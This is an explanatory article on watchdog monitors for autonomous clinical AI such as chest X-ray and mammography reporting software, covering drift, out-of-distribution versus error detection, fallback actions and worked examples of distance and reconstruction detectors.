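# Watchdog monitors for high-autonomy clinical AI: detecting unfamiliar inputs and degraded performance

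## What a watchdog monitor is and why autonomy makes it matter

A watchdog monitor is a check that runs beside a clinical artificial intelligence (AI) system and raises an alarm, or hands the case to a person, when it detects signs of a problem such as an unfamiliar input, an unreliable output or a slow fall in accuracy. For most of the past twenty years, medical AI advised a clinician who looked at the same case and could overrule it. Some products now act without that review. The clinician used to catch many of the software's errors, and a monitor is meant to recover part of that protection.

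One example is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which writes the final report on some chest X-rays with no radiologist reading them. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that it received the CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, in March 2022. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the software reports only images that it is highly confident show nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologist.

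In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a general practitioner sends a 60-year-old woman for a chest X-ray. The X-ray shows a faint nodule half hidden behind a rib, but the software classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Within minutes, the practitioner receives a normal report and tells the patient that all is well. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that raises no alarm, and nothing in the hospital's records marks it as a mistake.

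Suppose the hospital has a monitor and installed a new X-ray machine that week. The machine's images have a contrast unlike anything in the data the company used to develop ChestLink. Before the report goes out, the monitor, a separate program, measures how far the image is from those data, finds that the distance exceeds a set limit and raises an alarm. The hospital's system holds back the automatic report and adds the image to the list of a radiologist, who sees the nodule. In this example, ChestLink is the primary model, meaning the clinical AI being monitored. The radiologist's reading is the fallback, meaning whatever replaces the AI's action after an alarm. An image this unlike the development data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

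That catch was lucky, though. If the old machine had taken the picture, the same nodule would probably have passed both programs, because a small shadow hardly changes how familiar an image looks as a whole. Many real misses are of this kind. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another product, Annalise CXR, silently for a year at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites in the UK, and most of the findings it missed were subtle or overlapping lesions. A monitor can also lack context. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a normal X-ray in a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still call for a CT scan, but a monitor that examines only the image has no more information about the cough than the primary model does.

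ChestLink partly fills the role of a monitor by referring doubtful images, but this relies on the primary model's own confidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) warns that a single bad input, such as an unreadable image, can produce a confident wrong prediction. A separate check adds protection when it fails on different cases from the model it monitors.

### Single cases and streams of cases

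The monitor in the story checked one image in real time, before the report took effect. Other monitors track a stream of cases over days or weeks. Guan and colleagues link this difference to two kinds of failure: an isolated bad input causes a sudden "hard failure", while a gradual change in the patients or equipment causes a "soft failure" that nobody may notice without continuous tracking. A case monitor can protect the patient whose image it checks, while a stream monitor usually raises an alarm too late to help the patients whose cases triggered it. But a stream monitor can detect changes that no single image shows, such as a fall over one month in the share of images that the software clears.

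A stream monitor's method depends on whether it has labels, which are the correct answers for cases, taken from an expert reading, a later test or the patient's outcome. Guan and colleagues' monitor uses labels to compute an accuracy measure on recent cases and raises an alarm when it falls more than a set margin below its value in the original validation. Without labels, a monitor can only compare the recent distribution of inputs or outputs with an earlier one and raise an alarm when the distance between them passes a threshold. This comparison detects change, which may or may not be harmful.

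Breast screening now has a commercial stream monitor. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Its monitor, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals at each screening site, along with the rates of cancer detection and recall for further tests. When the signals leave defined limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

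Some of those signals change slowly. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives the detection rate in Vara's main study, PRAIM, as 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support. At that rate, a site that screens 2,000 women a month would expect to find about 13 cancers, and chance alone often shifts that count by three or four. If the AI began to miss one cancer in ten, the site would detect about one fewer a month, a drop that would take a long time to distinguish from chance. The Next Web also notes that PRAIM tested radiologists reading with AI support, a different mode from the one now certified, so its results don't show how fast ATMON would detect a fault in unreviewed reporting.

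### Levels of autonomy

A monitor matters more when the AI may do more on its own. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) adapts the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper does not place these products on the scale, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Level | Who decides | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | A radiologist does every step by hand | None |
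| 1, radiologist assistance | A radiologist, with software that stores and adjusts images | Digital image archives |
| 2, partial automation | Software sorts or suggests; no diagnosis is final without a radiologist's approval | Tools that mark suspicious areas on mammograms; ChestLink as a sorter of worklists |
| 3, conditional automation | Software, under predefined conditions; a radiologist must be available outside them | ChestLink reporting normal X-rays; Vara's autonomous triage; IDx-DR |
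| 4, high automation | Software, which asks for a person in complex cases | None of these |
| 5, full automation | Software, from first analysis to final report | None of these |

ChestLink appears twice because the level depends on both the product and how a hospital uses it. Oxipit says full automation "proved premature" at Leiden University Medical Centre because it was difficult to bring clinical context into the algorithm, so the hospital fed ChestLink's normal-or-abnormal classifications into the radiologists' worklist instead. When the software reports alone, level 3 fits better than level 4 because it handles one kind of image and issues one kind of report. The argument for level 4 is that it refers images it cannot classify with confidence.

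In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. Most systems built on language models are less autonomous. At the top level in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), an agent drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a fully autonomous level for medical agents in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, but judge that no current system fully achieves it.

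High autonomy means that the AI's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. On the radiology scale, it begins at level 3, where the software decides while conditions match those of its training and a radiologist takes over when they do not. The definition of that level does not include a way to notice that conditions have changed, and a radiologist who never sees the images cannot notice it. Ghuwalewala and colleagues raise continuous monitoring only under level 5, although it is needed from level 3.

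### Reading the accuracy figures

Claims about these products use four measures. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the software flags for a radiologist, and specificity is the share of normal images that it clears. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have any abnormality. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that are abnormal.

Developers of autonomous software set the threshold for high sensitivity, which lowers specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%. In a press release about a Finnish preprint on 10,000 primary-care X-rays, Oxipit (2022) reports a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% for ChestLink. At those rates, ChestLink clears just over a third of the normal images and sends the rest to a radiologist, along with nearly all the abnormal ones.

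Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, collected the underlying counts from eleven studies. Two of these studies show the effect of prevalence. The Danish study tested ChestLink on hospital patients, where two thoracic radiologists supplied the labels and a third settled disagreements. The South Korean study simulated AI reading in a health-screening population, and Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed its counts from the published rates.

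| | Danish hospitals | South Korean screening |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, flagged | 1,090 | 632 |
| Abnormal, cleared as normal | 10 | 18 |
| Normal, flagged | 309 | 2,729 |
| Normal, cleared | 120 | 2,508 |
| Prevalence | 72% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Specificity | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 19% |
| Abnormal images among those cleared | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 18 of 2,526 (0.7%) |

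The Danish software has the better sensitivity, but one in 13 of the images it cleared was abnormal, compared with one in 140 in South Korea. Most of that gap arises because more of the Danish patients had abnormal images. If the Danish software kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 10,000 people, 11% of whom had an abnormal image, it would still miss 10 of the 1,100 abnormal images, but it would also clear about 2,490 normal ones, so only 0.4% of the cleared images would be abnormal. In practice, sensitivity would probably change too, because screening populations tend to have milder disease. A hospital therefore can't learn much about how often its "normal" reports will be wrong from a certificate or brochure that quotes only sensitivity.

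Overall accuracy can mislead even more. One Indian study in the same review covered 1,012,851 X-rays. The software classified 99.9% of them correctly but missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033).

The same arithmetic applies to the monitor, with the primary model's errors in place of the disease. In the NHS trial, Annalise CXR classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them. Storey and colleagues report this as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but it is 0.25%, or one in 400, of those that would have gone unread. A monitor that caught 90% of such errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct results would catch about 28 of the 31 misses and raise some 1,240 false alarms. A radiologist would have to read all the flagged images, about 45 for each significant miss found.

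### What disappears when clinicians stop reading

Radiology departments have long checked their work through discrepancy audits, in which they compare a report with another reading or with later findings and count the disagreements. The same audits can cover an AI system that works beside radiologists, because every case has a human report to compare with the software's output. Nash and colleagues observe that these audits are no longer available once radiologists leave the reporting process. They doubt that incident reports would be an adequate substitute, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

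A radiologist still reads the flagged images, so the hospital can still count how many were abnormal and calculate the positive predictive value. But it no longer learns how many of the cleared images were abnormal. In the Danish example, the hospital would know that the software had cleared 130 images, but not that 10 of them were abnormal. Without that breakdown it cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity, and the case for autonomous reporting rests on sensitivity.

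Staged deployment does not solve this. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes a retrospective audit of a hospital's images, then a supervised period in which radiologists and the company's staff validate the reports, and only then autonomous use. The company says that more than 500,000 images passed through supervised pilots and that, with a sensitivity of 99%, the system made no clinically relevant errors at the pilot sites. At that sensitivity, the system misses one abnormal image in a hundred, so the claim depends on who judged relevance, and how. More importantly, the supervised period produces labels because people are reading the images, and the labels stop when autonomous use begins.

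The large British evaluations also depended on human reports. Annalise CXR's 31 misses came to light because clinicians had reported all 63,083 X-rays in the usual way. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports. The software called 426 images normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of those had clinically significant findings. Under autonomous reporting, there would be no clinician's report to reveal those 426 disagreements. British law still requires a human signatory, so hospitals there have not reached that point, but Nash and colleagues already suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the AI's "normal" images so that some labels are still collected.

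Human review was never a perfect check. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release about a later Danish study, the researcher Dr Plesner said AI could have reported more than 20% of chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. He also wanted a prospective trial before widespread use. Even if he is right about the average, a low error rate in a study was measured with that study's software, scanners and patients, and all three can change.

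### How performance slips

Such changes over time are called drift. Guan and colleagues classify drift by what changes in the relation between the model's input (X) and the correct answer (Y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while what a given input implies about the outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. The usual example is a new scanner that produces images of the same lungs with a different contrast or resolution. Moving a model to another hospital can have a similar effect. Ghuwalewala and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector, developed on data from Hong Kong hospitals, that did very well on Chinese data sets but worse on German ones.

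Label shift is a change in how common a condition is, P(Y), while its appearance on images stays the same. An outbreak of a familiar infection can cause it. If the prevalence of abnormal images doubled from 11% to 22% at the Danish sensitivity and specificity, missed cases would also double, from 10 to 20 per 10,000 patients. But the share of images that the software flags would rise only from 75% to 78%, because it already flags most of the normal ones. A disease new to medicine, as COVID-19 was in 2020, also brings appearances that were not in the development data.

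Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the right answer for the same input. For example, a model might predict the risk of death after heart surgery from a patient's age and test results. If surgeons adopt a safer technique, the model will overestimate the risk for patients with the same results as before. In its pure form, concept shift does not change the inputs, so a monitor that compares this month's patients with last year's finds no difference, and only outcomes can reveal the error. The monitor must also use the right measure to compare predictions with outcomes. Guan and colleagues describe a study of models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients correctly by risk while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. A monitor that tracked only ranking would have raised no alarm.

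## Deciding what the monitor must catch and what it may do

A hospital's specification for a monitor has to name each failure the monitor must catch, the signal that would reveal it, the time allowed for an alarm and the action that follows. Asking for a monitor that "detects problems" isn't enough, because no single signal would reveal a strange image, a software fault and a change in surgical technique.

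Safety engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and turn it into a condition that a monitor can compute. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

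For autonomous chest X-ray reporting, the objective might be that no patient with a suspicious nodule receives a normal report. The second step is much harder here, because no laser measures nodules and the AI itself is the only instrument looking for them. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty with pedestrians, since a simple monitor can extract very little from raw camera pixels. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such requirements have to refer to the model's own inputs, internal values or outputs. The hospital's requirement might read: "If the body-part check does not identify a frontal chest X-ray, hold the automatic report and add the image to the radiologist's list within one minute." A tester can check this by submitting a knee X-ray.

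The table below applies this to a hypothetical system that, like ChestLink, reports normal chest X-rays on its own. The time limits are invented.

| Failure | Signal | Time limit for the alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part | A separate body-part check disagrees with the order | Before the report goes out | Withhold the report; the radiographer corrects the order or repeats the image |
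| Poor image | Blur, exposure or missing lung edges outside set limits | Before the patient leaves the room | Repeat the image, or send it to a radiologist |
| New disease | An image unlike the development data; an unexplained rise in flagged images | Before the report for one image; one week for a rise | Send the image to a radiologist; suspend automatic reports if cases cluster |
| Software fault | Stored test images no longer give their stored results | One hour | Stop automatic reports; re-read those issued since the last good test |
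| Confident error on an ordinary image | Disagreement with a second model, or with an expert who re-reads the image later | Before the report for a second model; one month for re-reading | Send the image to a radiologist; recall the patient if the report has gone out |
| Slow decline | More misses in an audit sample, meaning cases drawn at random for experts to read again | Three months | Require a radiologist's approval for each report until someone finds the cause |

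Images of the wrong body part need a row because diagnostic software without screening may still produce a probability for an irrelevant image (*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). A software fault can be as simple as a module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit, an example from Hodge, Paterson and Habli's *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). In radiology, an update might change how the software scales pixel values. Running stored test images would expose the change within the hour, because the hospital already knows what the software should return for them.

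In the row for confident errors, neither the image nor the model's confidence gives any sign of a problem. The nodule behind the rib is an example, and only a second opinion of some kind can reveal it.

Each time limit should depend on how soon an error could cause harm. Radiologists usually have days to correct a report on a small nodule, but may have less than an hour if the patient has a collapsed lung. The limit also has to cover the whole response, including the radiologist's review. An alarm within a second does little for the patient with the collapsed lung if a radiologist takes two hours to reach a new item on the worklist.

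A specification can also exempt some errors from monitoring. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have otherwise. In the X-ray system, a radiologist reads every flagged image, so a case monitor needs to check only the images that the software clears. In the NHS trial of Annalise CXR, the software cleared about a fifth of the images.

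### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target, because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

A model's scope can be defined as the set of inputs it gets right. If f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope is D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm on every input outside D_f and on no others. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor raises an alarm on every input from outside the training distribution, whatever the model's answer. Two models trained on the same data will probably make different mistakes, but a perfect OOD monitor would raise the same alarms for both.

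Invented counts for 10,000 automatic "normal" reports show how far the two can diverge.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,770 | 30 | 9,800 |
| Unfamiliar image | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |

In this example, unfamiliarity is a strong warning sign, because the AI is wrong on 10% of the unfamiliar images and only 0.3% of the familiar ones. But a perfect OOD monitor would catch only 20 of the 50 errors, because familiar images are so much more common. It would also raise 180 false alarms.

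Guérin and colleagues tested the idea on public collections of small, everyday, non-medical images. They paired each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two neural networks, for 54 tests in all. Some sets showed categories the network had never learned, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some had been manipulated to fool the network. The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a flawless OOD monitor. On new categories, every alarm caught an error, because the network could only answer with categories it had learned. But in most of these tests the monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. On the other sets, it missed a larger share of errors, and many of its alarms fell on correct answers.

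That 7% should not be applied to a hospital, because it depends on the share of images that are unfamiliar. Where unfamiliar images are rare, as in the invented table, even a perfect OOD monitor could miss well over half of the errors.

The choice of target also affected which monitor looked best. Of six existing methods, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A buyer who compared monitors only on that second task could choose one that catches fewer errors.

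There is also no agreed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images step by step, at one level accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but the network still got more than 80% of the images right. Whether those images count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of 24 detection methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI, describes a test design that treats images with an altered appearance as in-distribution if their categories stay the same. Guérin and colleagues count such images as out-of-distribution.

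Later researchers have largely accepted the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, add that tests of a monitor must still cover each kind of unfamiliar input, because a monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another.

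The term "out-of-model-scope" has no settled meaning. Guérin and colleagues use it for an input that the model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input that fails to activate the internal features the network relies on. A hospital that sees the term in a supplier's brochure should ask which meaning applies.

The closest medical test comes from Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their primary model identified which of four standard views a fetal ultrasound image showed. They built uncertainty monitors on that model and on classifiers trained for other tasks, such as recognising which scanner took the image. The scanner-based monitors were best at detecting images from other hospitals, including lower-quality ones from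 older machines in Africa. But when Wong and colleagues used the monitors to withhold doubtful answers, the remaining answers were generally more accurate with the monitors built on the primary model. They advise judging a drift monitor by how well it detects changed data, and a system that refers cases to clinicians by how well it withholds wrong answers.

Unfamiliarity may still belong in the specification because detecting it is easier to test than detecting errors. Testing whether a monitor catches errors requires a collection of them, and good products make few. At the NHS trial's rate of one significant miss per 400 cleared images, experts would have to read about 40,000 cleared images to collect 100 misses. Unfamiliar images take almost no effort to collect by comparison, since any hospital has knee X-rays.

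Hodge and colleagues give a stronger reason. Safety claims about an autonomous system hold only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its developer specified and tested it. For a chest X-ray product, these might be frontal images of adults taken on specified machines. The software may well read a ten-year-old's X-ray correctly, but if nobody has measured how often it reads such images correctly, a radiologist should read that one. A careful hospital would want the monitor to flag the image, even though the alarm counts as false if the AI turns out to be right.

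A model can also fail on inputs inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European traffic-sign reader. A Chinese sign lies outside its domain, but the reader may also fail on a rare European sign that appeared in few training images, or on one it did not learn in training. A sensible specification therefore requires the monitor to enforce the domain boundary as a fixed rule, and measures its overall performance by the share of errors it catches.

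### A simple checker beside a complex model

Engineers have long put simple checkers beside components too complex to verify. In the neural simplex architecture, which Ferreira and colleagues describe, a neural network controls a machine while a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. If it detects any, control passes to a simpler program that performs less well but is known to be safe. The monitor must also be simple, because its value lies in being more reliable than the network it checks.

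The pattern works best when a safe limit can be set without knowing the right answer. For example, an anaesthesia machine that adjusts a patient's gas mixture should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air. A checker can enforce that limit without calculating the ideal mixture. Diagnosis has no such limit, because "normal" is always a permissible report. A checker for X-rays can apply simple rules to the image, but checking the diagnosis usually requires another trained model, which also makes errors.

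*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a simple monitor at the French carmaker Renault, where a neural network inspects photographs of welds. The monitor measures only brightness and blur, the two conditions that most affected the network's accuracy. An independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of defect, and between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. The laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld. The results therefore measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, and the share of the network's wrong verdicts it would catch is unknown.

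Kaakai and Raffi also list design principles from French industry, including that a monitor and the AI it checks should have no dangerous failure in common. In a hospital, the two might share training data, the software that prepares the images, a server, or a supplier who updates both on the same night. Two models trained on the same X-rays can miss the same nodule. Buying the monitor from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, so the specification should list what the two systems share.

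An independent monitor that examines only the image needs no access to the primary model, and a separate safety team can build it. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, it also has no information about that model's particular weaknesses. The ultrasound result fits this trade-off, since the monitors built on the primary model were better at withholding its errors. Using one monitor of each kind would be reasonable, as long as the hospital does not treat their agreement as proof.

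Another of the French principles is that the monitor must not itself create an unacceptable risk. If the hospital's system releases every report unless an alarm arrives, a monitor crash removes the protection and nobody notices. It is safer to release a report only after the monitor explicitly passes that image, and to treat a missing response as an alarm. A faulty monitor that passes everything is harder to spot, because its output looks the same as that of a working monitor with nothing to flag. Staff can find this fault by sending through a few known bad images every morning.

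A monitor can also fail by raising alarms on everything, which in effect switches the AI off. In the NHS trial, the software cleared about 34 images a day across five sites, so radiologists there could probably read them all without it for a while. A hospital that had cut its reading staff because of the software might not be able to.

Kaakai and Raffi assume that one wrong answer does no serious harm, because industrial systems have other safeguards behind the AI, and they worry more about errors that persist. Their design therefore includes checks on the present, the recent past and the near future, though they report results only for the present. The assumption fails for autonomous reporting, because no one else reads the image and one wrong report can delay a cancer diagnosis.

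### What the monitor may do

The mildest action is to warn someone and let the output stand. This suits a stream monitor that alerts engineers to a slow change. Under high autonomy, a warning does little to protect a single case, because the general practitioner who receives "normal, but image quality uncertain" usually can't check the image.

Withholding the output prevents a wrong report from taking effect, but the case still needs a correct one. Unless someone is responsible for the missing report, the practitioner may assume that the queue is slow. Routing the case to a clinician solves this if one is free and knows why the case was referred. A radiologist who sees "possible wrong patient position" will look for something different from one who sees "second model suspects a nodule". Too many referrals would overwhelm the clinicians who have to read them.

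Reducing a system's autonomy changes what it may do in every case. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of permission for clinical AI: it may raise alerts, then make recommendations that a person reviews, then act within narrow limits under supervision. A system would move up as evidence of its safety accumulates. A monitor can also move a system back down, as when an alarm from Vara's ATMON returns a screening site's mammograms to radiologists. The proposal is conceptual, so it does not establish how well such steps work in practice, and two of its three authors work for a health technology company.

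Ferreira and colleagues explain that stopping the system, the most drastic action, may not be the safest. A self-driving car that brakes to a halt on a motorway can cause a crash, and one that hands control to its driver is dangerous if the driver has only a second to react. The same holds in medicine whenever the patient depends on the output and nobody is ready to take over.

Suppose an emergency department has no radiologist at night. Its software clears normal X-rays and alerts staff to collapsed lungs, and a fault cuts the share of collapsed lungs it detects from 95% to 80%. Among 20 patients with a collapsed lung, the faulty software would still raise an alert for 16, compared with 19 before, but it would raise none if it were switched off. A mistaken normal report, however, may lead a doctor to stop looking. The better fallback here is to block the normal reports, keep the alerts,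 and tell staff that the absence of an alert no longer rules out a collapsed lung.

### The precedent of closed-loop devices

Medicine already has machines that act without a clinician's approval at each step. A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body, calculates a treatment, delivers it and measures again. An automated insulin system does this with a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump.

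If the sensor fails, continuing automated insulin delivery and stopping it are both unsafe. An algorithm that continues on false readings could deliver too much insulin and cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. If the pump stops for hours, a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, could develop a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), its final but non-binding guidance for manufacturers. The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. In FDA's example, a drug-delivery device loses its sensor, notifies the user and continues at a preset level. FDA lists automated insulin delivery among the devices covered but describes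 no fallback specific to it. For an insulin pump, the same approach would mean returning to a background rate that the patient and clinician had already chosen.

A fixed rate is safe for a limited time, and usually only if a person steps in. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, whether the user can reach the controls and what training the response requires. Manufacturers should also verify that users can perform the expected tasks. The device should show how much drug it has delivered, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that the algorithm does not repeat a dose.

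Other safeguards work before any fault occurs. FDA suggests that a device start automatic treatment only when it has enough information about the patient. It also suggests limits on the dose, on how fast the dose changes and on the running total, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. The limit on the total matters for insulin, which keeps lowering blood sugar for hours. A log of mode changes and clinicians' interventions lets investigators reconstruct a failure.

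The precedent has limits for diagnostic AI. A glucose sensor gives the insulin algorithm frequent feedback on its last dose, but an autonomous X-ray reader may never receive feedback on whether its report was right. FDA also says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it asks manufacturers to discuss designs that use it with the agency.

Its warning that a closed-loop device can hide the deterioration it is treating does carry over. For example, a pump might hold a patient's blood pressure steady with a drug while the patient bleeds internally. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal, and the only sign of trouble is the rising dose. A monitor for such a device has to track the dose as well as the pressure.

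## Screening each input before the AI acts on it

A screen checks an input before the primary model's answer takes effect. The cheapest screens read a few fields in the image file, while the most expensive need a second neural network and thousands of reference images. A hospital should run the cheap ones first, both to save money and because a simple rule sometimes catches an error more reliably than a statistical detector.

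### File and metadata rules

Hospitals store most medical images as DICOM files, a standard format that holds the picture and fields for the type of scan, the body part, the view, the machine and the patient's date of birth. Rules compare those fields with the primary model's operational design domain. For an autonomous chest X-ray product, they might require a frontal chest X-ray, a patient aged 18 or over and a machine on the supplier's list.

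These rules fail when the fields are wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found frequent labelling errors in CT exams. The paper adds that human readers currently catch images of the wrong type, a safeguard that disappears under high autonomy.

The fields a rule checks can also be empty. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a public collection of 3,000 chest X-rays from Hanoi in which only 468 files recorded the patient's age. An adults-only rule could not have checked the other 84%. A hospital's own files are usually more complete, but the rule should still refer any image with no recorded age.

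For patient records, the equivalent rules check units, plausible ranges and missing values. A blood potassium of 45 mmol/L, for example, is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. Prediction software often fills gaps in a record before it runs the model. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, worked with 44,837 intensive care patients at three Dutch hospitals and filled gaps with fixed values or medians. Because a median is by definition an ordinary value, a screen that runs after this step could miss a patient whose measurements are mostly missing, so the missing-value check has to run before the gaps are filled.

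### Image-quality checks

Quality checks compute blur, exposure and contrast from the pixels, as the weld monitor at Renault did. They need no access to the primary model, but someone has to test how much blur it takes to lower the model's accuracy. They give almost no information about what the image shows, so a sharp, well-exposed knee X-ray would pass even if the primary model was built for chest X-rays. Zamzmi and colleagues tried to separate chest X-rays from other medical images with simple brightness statistics and measures of texture, and neither was good enough.

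A finer check measures the balance between coarse and fine patterns in an image, which reflects sharpness, noise and the type of machine. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) used a Fourier transform to separate the two kinds of pattern. The researchers, who work for the French X-ray software company AZmed, trained models on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from Stanford and three other sources. When they grouped the test images by this balance, accuracy varied more between the groups than between random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much.

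Accuracy was often much lower on the images with the oddest profiles, but on some Spanish images it was higher. An odd profile is therefore a reason to doubt that the usual accuracy figure applies, but only weak evidence that a given answer is wrong. The method finds risky groups of images in a stored collection, so a hospital would still have to adapt it to flag single images.

### Distance from familiar cases

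A distance detector describes each case by a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far a new case lies from the familiar ones. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which comes from this formula:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new case's list of features and μ is the average list for the familiar cases. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

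Two features are enough to work an example by hand. Suppose the familiar patients have an average blood pressure of 120/80. Both the upper and the lower reading have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The matrix Σ then has 100 in its two diagonal places and 80 in the other two. If a patient's upper reading is *a* above average and the lower reading is *b* above average, the formula becomes:

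D² = (100a² − 160ab + 100b²) / 3,600

A patient with a pressure of 140/100 is 20 above average on both readings, which gives D² = (40,000 − 64,000 + 40,000) / 3,600, or 4.4. For a patient with 140/60, *b* is −20, so the middle term changes sign and D² rises to 40. Both patients are two standard deviations from the average on each reading, so separate range checks would treat them alike. The second patient's D² is higher because a high upper reading with a low lower one is rare among familiar patients. If the readings follow a bell curve, only 1% of familiar patients have a D² above 9.2, and a limit set there would flag the second patient and pass the first.

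For images, the features are usually internal values of a neural network, often hundreds or thousands per image. An engineer runs the familiar images through the network, stores the μ and Σ of their features, and computes D² for each new image. Some detectors instead use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of features and ignores their magnitude.

### Reconstruction error

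An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into a short code and rebuilds the case from that code. It trains only on familiar cases, so its compression suits them. An unfamiliar case should come back distorted, and the size of the distortion is the alarm score.

In the blood pressure example, suppose the code can hold only one number. Since the two readings usually move together, a sensible code is the average of their deviations from 120 and 80. The decoder then adds this average to 120 and to 80 to reconstruct the readings.

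| Blood pressure | D² | Code | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140/100 | 4.4 | +20 | 140/100 | 0 |
| 140/60 | 40 | 0 | 120/80 | 800 |
| 200/160 | 71 | +80 | 200/160 | 0 |

Both detectors flag 140/60. But the autoencoder misses 200/160, a medical emergency, because its code can represent extreme readings in that direction and it rebuilds this one without error. Real autoencoders are more complicated, but they can also miss an unfamiliar case that they rebuild well.

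### The primary model's own confidence

A classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With scores of 4 for "normal" and 1 for "abnormal", the probability of "normal" is about 95%. The simplest confidence detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is too low.

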